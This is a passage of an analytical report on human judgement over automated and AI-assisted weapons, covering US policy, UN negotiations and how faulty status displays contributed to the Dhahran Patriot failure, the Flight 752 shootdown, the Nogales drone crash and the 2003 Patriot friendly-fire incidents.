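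Software that proposes targets to a headquarters is better documented, though it doesn't fire anything. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data. Using it, 20 people in one Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, US commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A person still decides, but each person may make far more decisions.

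US plans go further than current practice. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and states that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That can be true even though Phalanx fires automatically, because a weapon can select targets by fixed rules without AI.

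### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate", so the judgement may come when an operator approves a target, or earlier, when an officer switches on an automatic mode.

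The directive is more specific about the operator's interface, which must be easy for a trained operator to understand, give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. There is no rule on what the display must show, how old its data may be or how much time an operator must have.

The policy includes the limits on place and time that were the main reply in the argument above. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can only break off.

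The department's test director can order extra tests for each new or changed operating state, including engagement modes, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require new trials of the whole system. This is sensible because an automatic mode that is safe in itself can still be dangerous if a restart or a fault can switch it on.

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The exemption for defending bases, ships and vehicles also covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

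The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the directive's latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

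The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid use of AI, but it also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. It contains no rule on whether someone must approve each shot.

Congress may put some of the requirements into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement and responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of such technologies, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but does not specify what human judgement would involve. The full Senate had not taken up the bill by 17 November, Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026)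 noted. The House had passed its own version, and both bills expire unless Congress agrees on a final text by 3 January 2027.

Written requirements don't guarantee that people will follow them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including target recognition. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that those principles come from a memo and are not binding. The department has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the problem is.

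### International rules

In 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary commitments that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It calls for training so that people who use or approve military AI understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote similar wording from a May 2025 draft by a UN expert group. In their own experiment, West Point cadets were less prone to the bias than the general public.

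The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. Before the November 2026 review conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, Khaama Press reported, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian, says Russia obstructed stronger limits by drawing out the talks. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, although it has strong military reasons to avoid restrictions.

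The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the compromise a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution in favour of negotiating an instrument.

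Existing law requires anyone who uses these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The ban would cover a drone that picks out soldiers by itself, while a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles would probably just be restricted.

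## How can a status display misstate the condition of the machine?

An officer who leaves a gun in automatic mode needs to know that the gun really is in that mode, that its radar works and that its compass reference is right. The officer usually gets this information from a display, which depends on the same computers and sensors as the weapon. One fault can therefore affect both the weapon and what the crew knows about it.

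### Five mechanisms

| Mechanism | Technical cause | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Old data shown as current | A data link or program stops, and the screen keeps the last values | Plausible readings that no longer follow events |
| Silent failure | The built-in tests don't cover the part or calculation that has failed | A normal screen |
| Mode error | One control or symbol has different meanings in different modes | A familiar setting, then an unexpected action |
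| Wrong internal reference | The computer's time, position or direction of north is off | Tracks in the wrong place, or no track at all |
| Summary that hides uncertainty | Software reduces many readings to one light or word | A green light, or "ready" |

Old data are hardest to notice when the symbols on the screen keep moving. If a radar loses an aircraft for a few sweeps, the software usually keeps moving its symbol along the last known course, which engineers call coasting. This is sensible for a short gap, but an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last detected position after 20 seconds, and within 15 kilometres after a minute, while the screen still shows a single point. The weapon's own status can also go out of date. If a launcher reports "four missiles, ready" and then loses power, the panel may keep showing those words.

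Silent failures occur because built-in tests mostly check whether parts respond and whether voltages are within limits, and a part can pass these tests while doing its job badly. A radar's range, for instance, falls with the fourth root of its receiver's sensitivity. If the receiver lost nine-tenths of its sensitivity, a radar that used to detect a given aircraft at 100 kilometres would detect it only within 56, and the screen would not show the aircraft beyond that distance.

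In a mode error, an operator does something that would be right in the mode they believe is active but is wrong in the actual mode. A crew that believes its gun is in manual mode may do nothing as a friendly jet flies towards the ship. If the gun is in automatic mode, it may shoot the jet down even if the crew has identified it correctly.

A wrong internal reference shifts many measurements together. If a radar's north is 20 degrees off, every aircraft appears 20 degrees to one side of its true position, but the tracks still agree with one another. The crew can discover the error only by comparing the picture with something outside the system, such as another unit's radar or an airliner whose route they know.

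A light with only two colours can't distinguish between working, broken and unknown. If the light stays green until a part reports a fault, a part that has stopped reporting won't change it. A single green light can also hide the combined risk of faults in many parts. Suppose ten parts have passed their tests, but each has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that its test missed. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one part is faulty is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent.

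### What an empty screen means

An empty screen can mean that nothing is there or that the radar isn't looking in the right place. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a missile is approaching, and a healthy radar detects 95 per cent of missiles and never gives a false alarm. The chance of a missile despite an empty screen is then:

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.6 per cent

If the radar is pointed at the wrong area, the empty screen provides no information and the risk stays at 10 per cent. A crew that thinks there is a one-in-five chance of this fault should put the risk at 2.6 per cent, more than four times the figure for a healthy radar.

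The crew can check the display by looking for something that should be on the screen, such as a radio mast or a friendly aircraft. This works only if the fault affects how that object appears as much as it affects how a real target appears.

### Dhahran: a clock error of a third of a second

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans. The attack wounded 97 others, and no Patriots were fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The newspaper passed on a report that a computer failure had "paralyzed" the system. The computer was in fact running, but it was searching the wrong part of the sky, as GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, then called the General Accounting Office.)

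The system looked for Scuds in three steps:

1. The radar searched with its whole beam until it detected an object that behaved like a Scud.
2. From the object's speed and the time of the last detection, the computer predicted where a Scud would appear next and placed its gate there.
3. If the radar found the object inside the gate, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and tracked it. The system ignored everything outside the gate.

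The prediction relied on a clock that counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so it read 36,000 after an hour. The computer had to convert that count into seconds, in effect by multiplying it by one tenth. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long. GAO's figures match a calculation that keeps 23 binary digits after the point and drops the rest:

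- 23 binary digits can represent fractions in steps of 1 ÷ 8,388,608.
- One tenth is 838,860.8 of those steps, which the computer cuts to 838,860.
- The lost 0.8 of a step makes each tenth of a second too short by 0.8 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.0000000954 seconds.
- In 100 hours there are 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error is 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds.

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO lists the error and the resulting shift of the gate for different running times:

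| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second, which would make the last shift 575 metres. The gate would have missed the Scud at either speed. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Israeli data had shown a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours, and Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which would take about 20 hours.

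The prediction needs only the short time between two detections, so if both times had the same error, it would cancel out. The usual explanation for why it didn't is that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but not others, so the two times had different errors.

GAO does not describe the battery's screens during the attack or mention any fault warning. Without a confirmed track, the crew had no target to engage. Checking the radar against a friendly jet might not have revealed the error, because how far the gate shifts depends on the target's speed. The same clock error would move the gate only 86 metres for a jet flying at 250 metres per second, and that would be within the limit if the gate was the same size.

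The remedy was to restart the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. By GAO's figures, a restart any time in the 20 hours before the attack would have kept the Scud inside the gate. The crew did not know this. Engineers had designed Patriot to spend only a few hours at one site, and officials assumed nobody would run it long enough to lose a target. The officials received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February, but they did not work out how long the old version could safely run. On 21 February, users received a message warning of "very long run times", but it gave no number. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

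The Israelis found the problem because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down.

The Scud might have hit the barracks even if the gate had been placed correctly, because there are doubts about how many Scuds Patriots destroyed in that war. But the clock error meant the battery could not fire at all. Twelve years later, Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake and fired at friendly aircraft.

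### Flight 752: a wrong direction for north

On 8 January 2020 a missile unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and it was expecting a counterattack. The weapon was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted shooting down the plane and blamed human error.

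A radar on a vehicle measures the direction of an aircraft relative to the vehicle. The computer then adds the vehicle's own heading to get a compass bearing:

compass bearing = vehicle's heading + bearing relative to the vehicle

If the stored heading is wrong, every compass bearing is wrong by the same amount. Iran's preliminary report of July 2020 put the error at 107 degrees and said that it "initiated a hazard chain", DW reported. The final report of March 2021 put it at 105. The airliner was on a heading of 309 degrees, but the battery took it as 56, according to World of Aviation. This matches the preliminary figure, since 309 + 107 − 360 = 56. Janes noted that the preliminary report gave 52 degrees in its text and 56 on its map, a difference too small to affect the explanation.

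| | In reality | On the misaligned display |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's heading | 309° (north-west) | 56° (north-east) |
| Where it seems to come from | South-east, the airport | South-west, the direction of Iraq |
| Height and climb | Climbing after take-off | Unchanged |
| Speed | Normal for an airliner after take-off | Unchanged |

The last two rows are hard to explain by the misalignment alone. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a team of officials with access to classified intelligence, agrees that the error probably made the airliner appear to come from Iraq. But the operator could in principle have noticed that the supposed cruise missile was climbing, though the team did not know how precisely this model displayed height. The operator may also have been assigned a sector to watch. With the display rotated, a sector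 that seemed to face Iraq would have contained the airport's departures, and he may have focused on them as incoming targets.

Other sources of information may not have helped. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian IFF equipment may use a different radio band from civil transponders. The team could not establish whether this launcher had IFF at all. The Tor-M1 can carry a camera, but it was dark at the time. Some countries mark civil air routes on older radar screens by hand, but on a rotated display an airliner on its normal route would appear to be outside that route.

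The operator seems to have classed the aircraft as a threat at 06:13:56, and he fired 43 seconds later. Iran says that in between he tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He was required to get the centre's approval before firing, but the launcher could evidently fire without it. He fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first.

Canada accepts much of this. The Government of Canada found no evidence that the shootdown was planned, and nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without permission. It disputed these parts of Iran's final report:

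| Iran's account | Canada's objection |
|---|---|
| The misalignment arose when the launcher moved 100 metres at 04:54 | It would probably have driven that far under its own power, which doesn't normally require realignment |
| The launcher was on standby until 06:07, five minutes before take-off | This does not fit a force on its highest alert, so the launcher was probably operating earlier |
| The operator's errors explain the shootdown | His commanders should have noticed the misalignment and corrected it |
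| The risk to flights leaving Tehran was "low" | Launchers on high alert stood near an international airport that was still open |

Iran International also reported the claim about the 100-metre move, and quoted Ukraine's foreign minister, who called the final report "a cynical attempt to hide the true reasons". Moving 100 metres changes the bearing of an aircraft 10 kilometres away by at most 0.6 degrees, so the distance itself can't be the explanation. The crew must have had a wrong reference for north, whether from this move or from before it. Canada's experts suggested another possibility but could not confirm it. If the launcher had arrived on a trailer with its power off, it could have lost its orientation and needed realigning at start-up.

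Whether the launcher's commanders had a chance to catch the error depends on when its radar was on. Nine flights left the airport that morning before flight 752, four of them after 04:54. If the radar was on, those flights would probably have appeared to come from the wrong direction too, and the commanders could have compared them with the civil radar data that Iran says the military had. If the radar was off until 06:07, flight 752 was the first departure they could have compared. Canada's experts concede that the misalignment would have been harder to find if the launcher was on standby with its radar off, but they dispute the standby claim, mainly on the basis of how air-defence forces normally behave. The launcher's recordings might settle the matter, but Iran has not released them.

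Iran suggested that the message failed because of jamming or overload. Canada found no sign of jamming and thought overload more likely. The broken link left the operator relying on the false picture on his own screen when he most needed information from others.

### Nogales: a camera setting becomes a fuel command

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B drone of US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The drone was unarmed, but the US Air Force flies a version of the same aircraft, the Reaper, with missiles and bombs. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in a letter titled *Safety Recommendation* (2007).

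The ground station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from one, while a Border Patrol agent used the other to control its camera. If the pilot's console failed, he could take over the camera console and fly from there. Both had a "condition lever", whose function depended on which console was flying the drone:

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the camera console |
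|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the second console. The checklist required him to match the levers first, but he did not consult it, and he later said he had been in a hurry. The second console's camera lever was in the middle, its usual position. When control passed to that console, that position became a command to cut off the fuel.

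The pilot saw the drone losing height but did not know why. The new console's main flight display did not include engine readings, because the camera operator didn't normally need them. A lower screen showed engine data and many warnings, but it did not rank the warnings by urgency, and every fault sounded the same tone. The pilot could not tell whether this console had also frozen. It had not, and he could probably have restarted the engine if he had recognised the problem in time.

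With the engine off, the drone ran on its battery and automatically shut down some equipment to save power, including its satellite link and its transponder. Air traffic controllers could then no longer identify it or see its height. The pilot sent it on a pre-programmed route meant for a lost radio link, but without engine power it sank below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and he could not regain control.

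The frozen console also displayed old data. The software gave no fault message when it locked up, so a pilot had to notice that some readings were updating too slowly or had stopped. Consoles had locked up nine times in three months, twice before take-off on the day of the accident. Staff cleared the fault by turning the power off and on again, but did not find the cause. After the last lockup before take-off, they swapped circuit boards between the consoles, which may only have moved the fault to the backup.

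The NTSB's probable cause included the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a required instructor. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. Even so, the design deserves much of the blame. In July 2004 a Coast Guard crew had shut down the engine of a very similar drone in the same way, though they were able to restart it. After the Nogales crash, someone proposed a lock that would prevent a change of console while the levers were in different positions, which would work even if a hurried pilot forgot the checklist. The agency had not been able to verify the change when it wrote the letter.

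### What a truthful status display must report

The table gives invented messages for the five things an operator most needs to know about the machine.

| What to report | Example of a message | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data age | "Last measurement 14 seconds ago" | The Nogales console has frozen |
| Sensor health | "Radar test echo found; IFF not tested since 03:10" | An empty screen may be due to a fault |
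| Active mode | "This console flies the aircraft. Lever: fuel off" | A camera setting has become an engine command |
| Last alignment check | "North checked 00:20; vehicle moved 04:54" | The bearings may be wrong |
| Next automatic action | "If the link fails: descend to 3,000 metres" | The drone may leave its permitted height |

The age of a displayed reading must be counted from when the sensor took the measurement. If the software counts from the last time it redrew the screen, old data will look current. The counter also has to keep running when the main program freezes, so it needs separate hardware or software.

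The display should show sensor health as "pass", "fail" or "unknown". The unnoticed IFF problems aboard the Gettysburg show why a missing test result should not appear as a pass. The test itself should cover as much of the chain as possible, from the antenna to the symbol on the screen.

An alignment check needs an independent reference and a limit. Checking a Patriot's clock against itself could not have revealed the clock's error. A display showing "running for 100 hours" would not have helped the crew at Dhahran much either, because nobody had told them that the limit was about 20 hours.

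The Nogales investigation found that pilots did not know what route their drone would initially take if it lost its link. One pilot had entered the height for that route at take-off but did not raise it when the drone moved to an area that required a greater height. If the link had then failed, the drone could have descended out of its reserved airspace. On a weapon, the display line for the next automatic action should also show whether the system will hold fire, keep attacking or return to an automatic mode after a fault or restart.

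Keeping all five items on the screen permanently could recreate the clutter at Nogales. The NTSB asked for visual and sound warnings in order of urgency, which suggests showing routine values small and giving more space to those that have changed or expired. Experiments are needed to test whether operators would then notice the information and act on it.

Designers can also make the machine block a dangerous action, as the proposed lock on changing consoles would. Such a block is harder to justify on a weapon. A launcher that could not fire until its crew had rechecked its alignment with north might have spared flight 752, but it could also leave the crew defenceless if a real missile arrived during the check.

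## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Both times, the Patriot crews believed they were firing at a missile. The misidentification mattered because Patriot units had no orders to shoot at aircraft in that war. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

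### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of two jets returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British Board of Inquiry. It gives only one clock time, so the table lists the other events in order.

| Stage | Aboard the Tornado | At the Patriot battery |
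|---|---|---|
| Before engine start | Ground crew test the encrypted IFF, and it passes | – |
| Return to Kuwait | The aircrew check that the IFF switches are set correctly | The crew is watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles |
| Start of the descent | The pilot begins to descend towards the base | The screen shows an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery, and an IFF question gets no reply |
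| Decision | The descent continues | The crew has about one minute, and fires |
| 02:48 local time, 23 March | The Patriot missile hits at 17,938 feet (about 5,470 metres) | The crew believes it has defended itself |

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile using rules about flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The rules were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began to descend. The Board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Neither government has published the speeds and angles involved.

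The computer would probably have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was about to change. But waiting could be fatal if the missile was real, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The crew was fully trained by the Army's standards, but its training had covered generic threats and had not focused on Iraqi weapons or spotting false alarms.

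A valid encrypted reply (Mode 4) would have prevented the system from labelling the Tornado a missile. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and that such a fault might not trigger a cockpit warning. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any IFF interrogation during the mission. A British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem, but that doesn't prove it received a reply from this one. There were procedures for flying home without IFF, but an aircrew that thought its IFF was working would not have known to use them.

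The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted this as a contributory factor. Loading the codes would have made a difference only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, which is doubtful if the whole transponder had lost power.

The crew also could not easily ask anyone else, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The battery had no data link of its own and reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Tornado followed the return procedures correctly, but those procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

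*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry, by CENTCOM, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired within its rules. The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but considered those rules too weak. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British view is more convincing because some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign, so a safe system can't treat a descending jet with no transponder signal as a missile.

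### An American pilot fires on a Patriot

Two days later, the radar warning receiver in a US F-16, which detects radar signals and tells the pilot what kind of weapon they probably belong to, reported a threat. The pilot believed that a radar had targeted his aircraft, so he fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a December 2004 news report.

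The Defense Science Board counts this as the third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot. The pilot was in much the same position as the crew that shot down the Tornado. A machine had warned him of a possible threat to his life, and he had little time to check. The incident shows that Patriot crews had some reason to fear missiles aimed at their radars, though this missile came from their own side.

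### The F/A-18

On the night of 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala in central Iraq. A user-submitted entry from the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* puts the shootdown at 00:45 local time on 3 April. CENTCOM released a summary of its investigation 20 months later, and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives this sequence:

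1. One Patriot battery took an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre.
2. The command centre also designated the jet's path as a missile track.
3. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile too. It concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself and the troops it was defending.
4. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.
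5. After an order from the command centre, two interceptors left their launcher.

The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, reported two white flashes in his night-vision equipment and tried to turn away. The interceptors destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to his father, who had spoken to Navy officials.

The agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because Patriot batteries use the same kind of radar and software. If the same fault or rule caused an error in both, the second report added almost no evidence.

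### Did an order to get ready fire the missiles?

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led a study of the two shootdowns for the Army after the war. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes the second shootdown to the combination of launcher and computer modes. After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before any shot, but the firing computers stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the false report came in, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. With a missile track on the screen and the computer in automatic mode, only the standby setting was preventing a launch, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

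This would be a mode error, since the same order would have been harmless if the battery had needed an operator's consent to fire. A precaution adopted after the first shootdown would also have helped cause the second, by giving a routine order about readiness the effect of an order to fire.

CENTCOM's public findings support parts of this account.

| Question | CENTCOM's summary, as the press reported it | Hawley |
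|---|---|---|
| What did the radar detect? | The F/A-18, which the crews took for a missile | A false track, caused by radar interference |
| What was the order? | To bring the battery to "launch status" | To bring the launchers to "ready" |
| What did the command centre intend? | It "had to quickly launch a countermissile" | To prepare for a possible shot |
| Why did the interceptors launch? | No explanation beyond a breach of procedure in obtaining launch status | The battery was in automatic mode |
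| Was anyone to be punished? | No disciplinary action was warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

In both accounts, the order concerned the state of the launchers, and the missiles launched afterwards. The quoted findings mention neither automatic mode nor a misunderstanding, and the phrase about having to launch quickly suggests that the staff wanted to fire. In the Washington Post's paraphrase, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. That may be the newspaper's reading of "launch status", because the sentence NBC News Clone quotes from the findings contains no separate order to fire.

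Hawley's team read the official inquiry reports, including secret ones, so he had better evidence than the journalists. His account also explains how a change of status led straight to a launch, which the official account leaves open. His account is credible, but outsiders cannot confirm it until the Army releases the logs.

The sources may not actually disagree about punishment, since CENTCOM could have rejected a reprimand that an Army board had recommended. According to Hawley, the board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls that judgment hindsight, and it was a lot to ask if the interceptors really took less than ten seconds.

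It is less clear what the radar detected. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which matches CENTCOM's account. In his version ten years later, there was no missile and the track did not belong to the jet. He wrote that the interceptor flew to the predicted location, switched on its seeker and found an F/A-18 while searching for a missile. Better classification rules would help if the radar was tracking the jet, but a phantom track calls for a way to detect interference.

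### Why 2 of 11 is not the error rate per aircraft

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds that Patriots let another six Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were going to land.

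The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, a figure critics often quote as an error rate. It leaves out the friendly aircraft that the batteries detected and did not fire on. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) during the 30 days of major combat, within range of some 60 Patriot units at one time or another.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
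|---|---|---|
| Engagements that were against friends | 2 ÷ 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties that ended in a Patriot shootdown | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| The same per observation, if each of 60 units saw each sortie once | 2 ÷ 2,460,000 | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The last two figures are rough. Many flights never came near a Patriot, while others crossed the view of several batteries more than once. The Defense Science Board says only that the possible observations ran into the millions. No public count exists of the times a screen showed a friendly jet as a missile and the crew held fire, so Patriots could have mislabeled friendly aircraft much more often than they fired on them.

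The 18 per cent figure is uncertain because it rests on only 11 cases, which give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent. It also combines two types of engagement with different results. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were against real ones, while the only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile was against the Tornado.

Both percentages can be correct because real targets were rare. There were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every ballistic missile that the Patriots engaged. With nine real targets, friendly aircraft would have made up less than 1 per cent of all engagements only if the Patriots had wrongly fired on fewer than one in about 450,000 sorties. They actually hit one in every 20,500, a rate more than 20 times higher.

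### Four explanations

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not share a reliable picture of the sky, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, in which the crew must let the system act quickly, rather than a sky with many friendly aircraft. The public summary does not describe what was wrong with the displays. The Board wanted operators to have more control and recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft.

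Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before 2003. Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly that high, but Patriot guards the crowded airspace below. Its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. Army tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, yet developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not include the warnings. After the apparent success against Scuds in 1991, the Army cut training and put less experienced people at the consoles. An Army board criticised the remaining training for "rote drills". In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

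He had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so his explanation is more than hindsight. It explains well why crews did not question a label, but less well why the label was wrong on those two nights, when thousands of other flights passed safely. Trusting the machine also served the crews well in the nine engagements of real missiles, and a fair judgement of that habit has to include them.

Theodore Postol, the physicist who challenged the Army's claims about the 1991 Scuds, suggested in 2004 that neighbouring Patriot radars could interfere with one another and produce tracks of missiles that did not exist. He presented this as an informed guess. It fits Hawley's later account of the F/A-18, and it could explain why two batteries reported a missile within seconds. It fits the Tornado poorly, because the British Board found that the aircraft's own flight path had met the criteria.

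*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT master's thesis, covers only the Tornado. It uses a method by the thesis supervisor, Nancy Leveson, which treats an accident as a failure to keep a whole system within safe limits. The analyst first lists requirements that must always hold, such as that a crew must have another way to identify an aircraft if the first one fails, and then examines why each level of command let them lapse. With no data link and no Mode 1 codes, the battery depended on Mode 4 alone, and the Tornado's aircrew had no indication that Mode 4 was not working on their aircraft.

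This approach shows that repairing the transponder would not have been enough, because the next aircraft with a faulty one would have faced the same danger. But McCarthy takes the facts mainly from the Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board, so the thesis does not independently confirm them.

Apart from Postol, whose theory concerns only the radar, these authors broadly agree that the crews had too little independent information to check a label they had been trained to trust. None of them treats a careless operator as the main cause. They differ on where to begin, with the Defense Science Board putting IFF first and Hawley the division of work between crew and computer.

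Evidence that could explain more about the shootdowns remains secret, including the Defense Science Board's full report and the Army's inquiries. CENTCOM's public summary did not explain how the crews mistook a jet for a faster missile. Releasing everything might still leave gaps, because the Board found that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

### What the military changed

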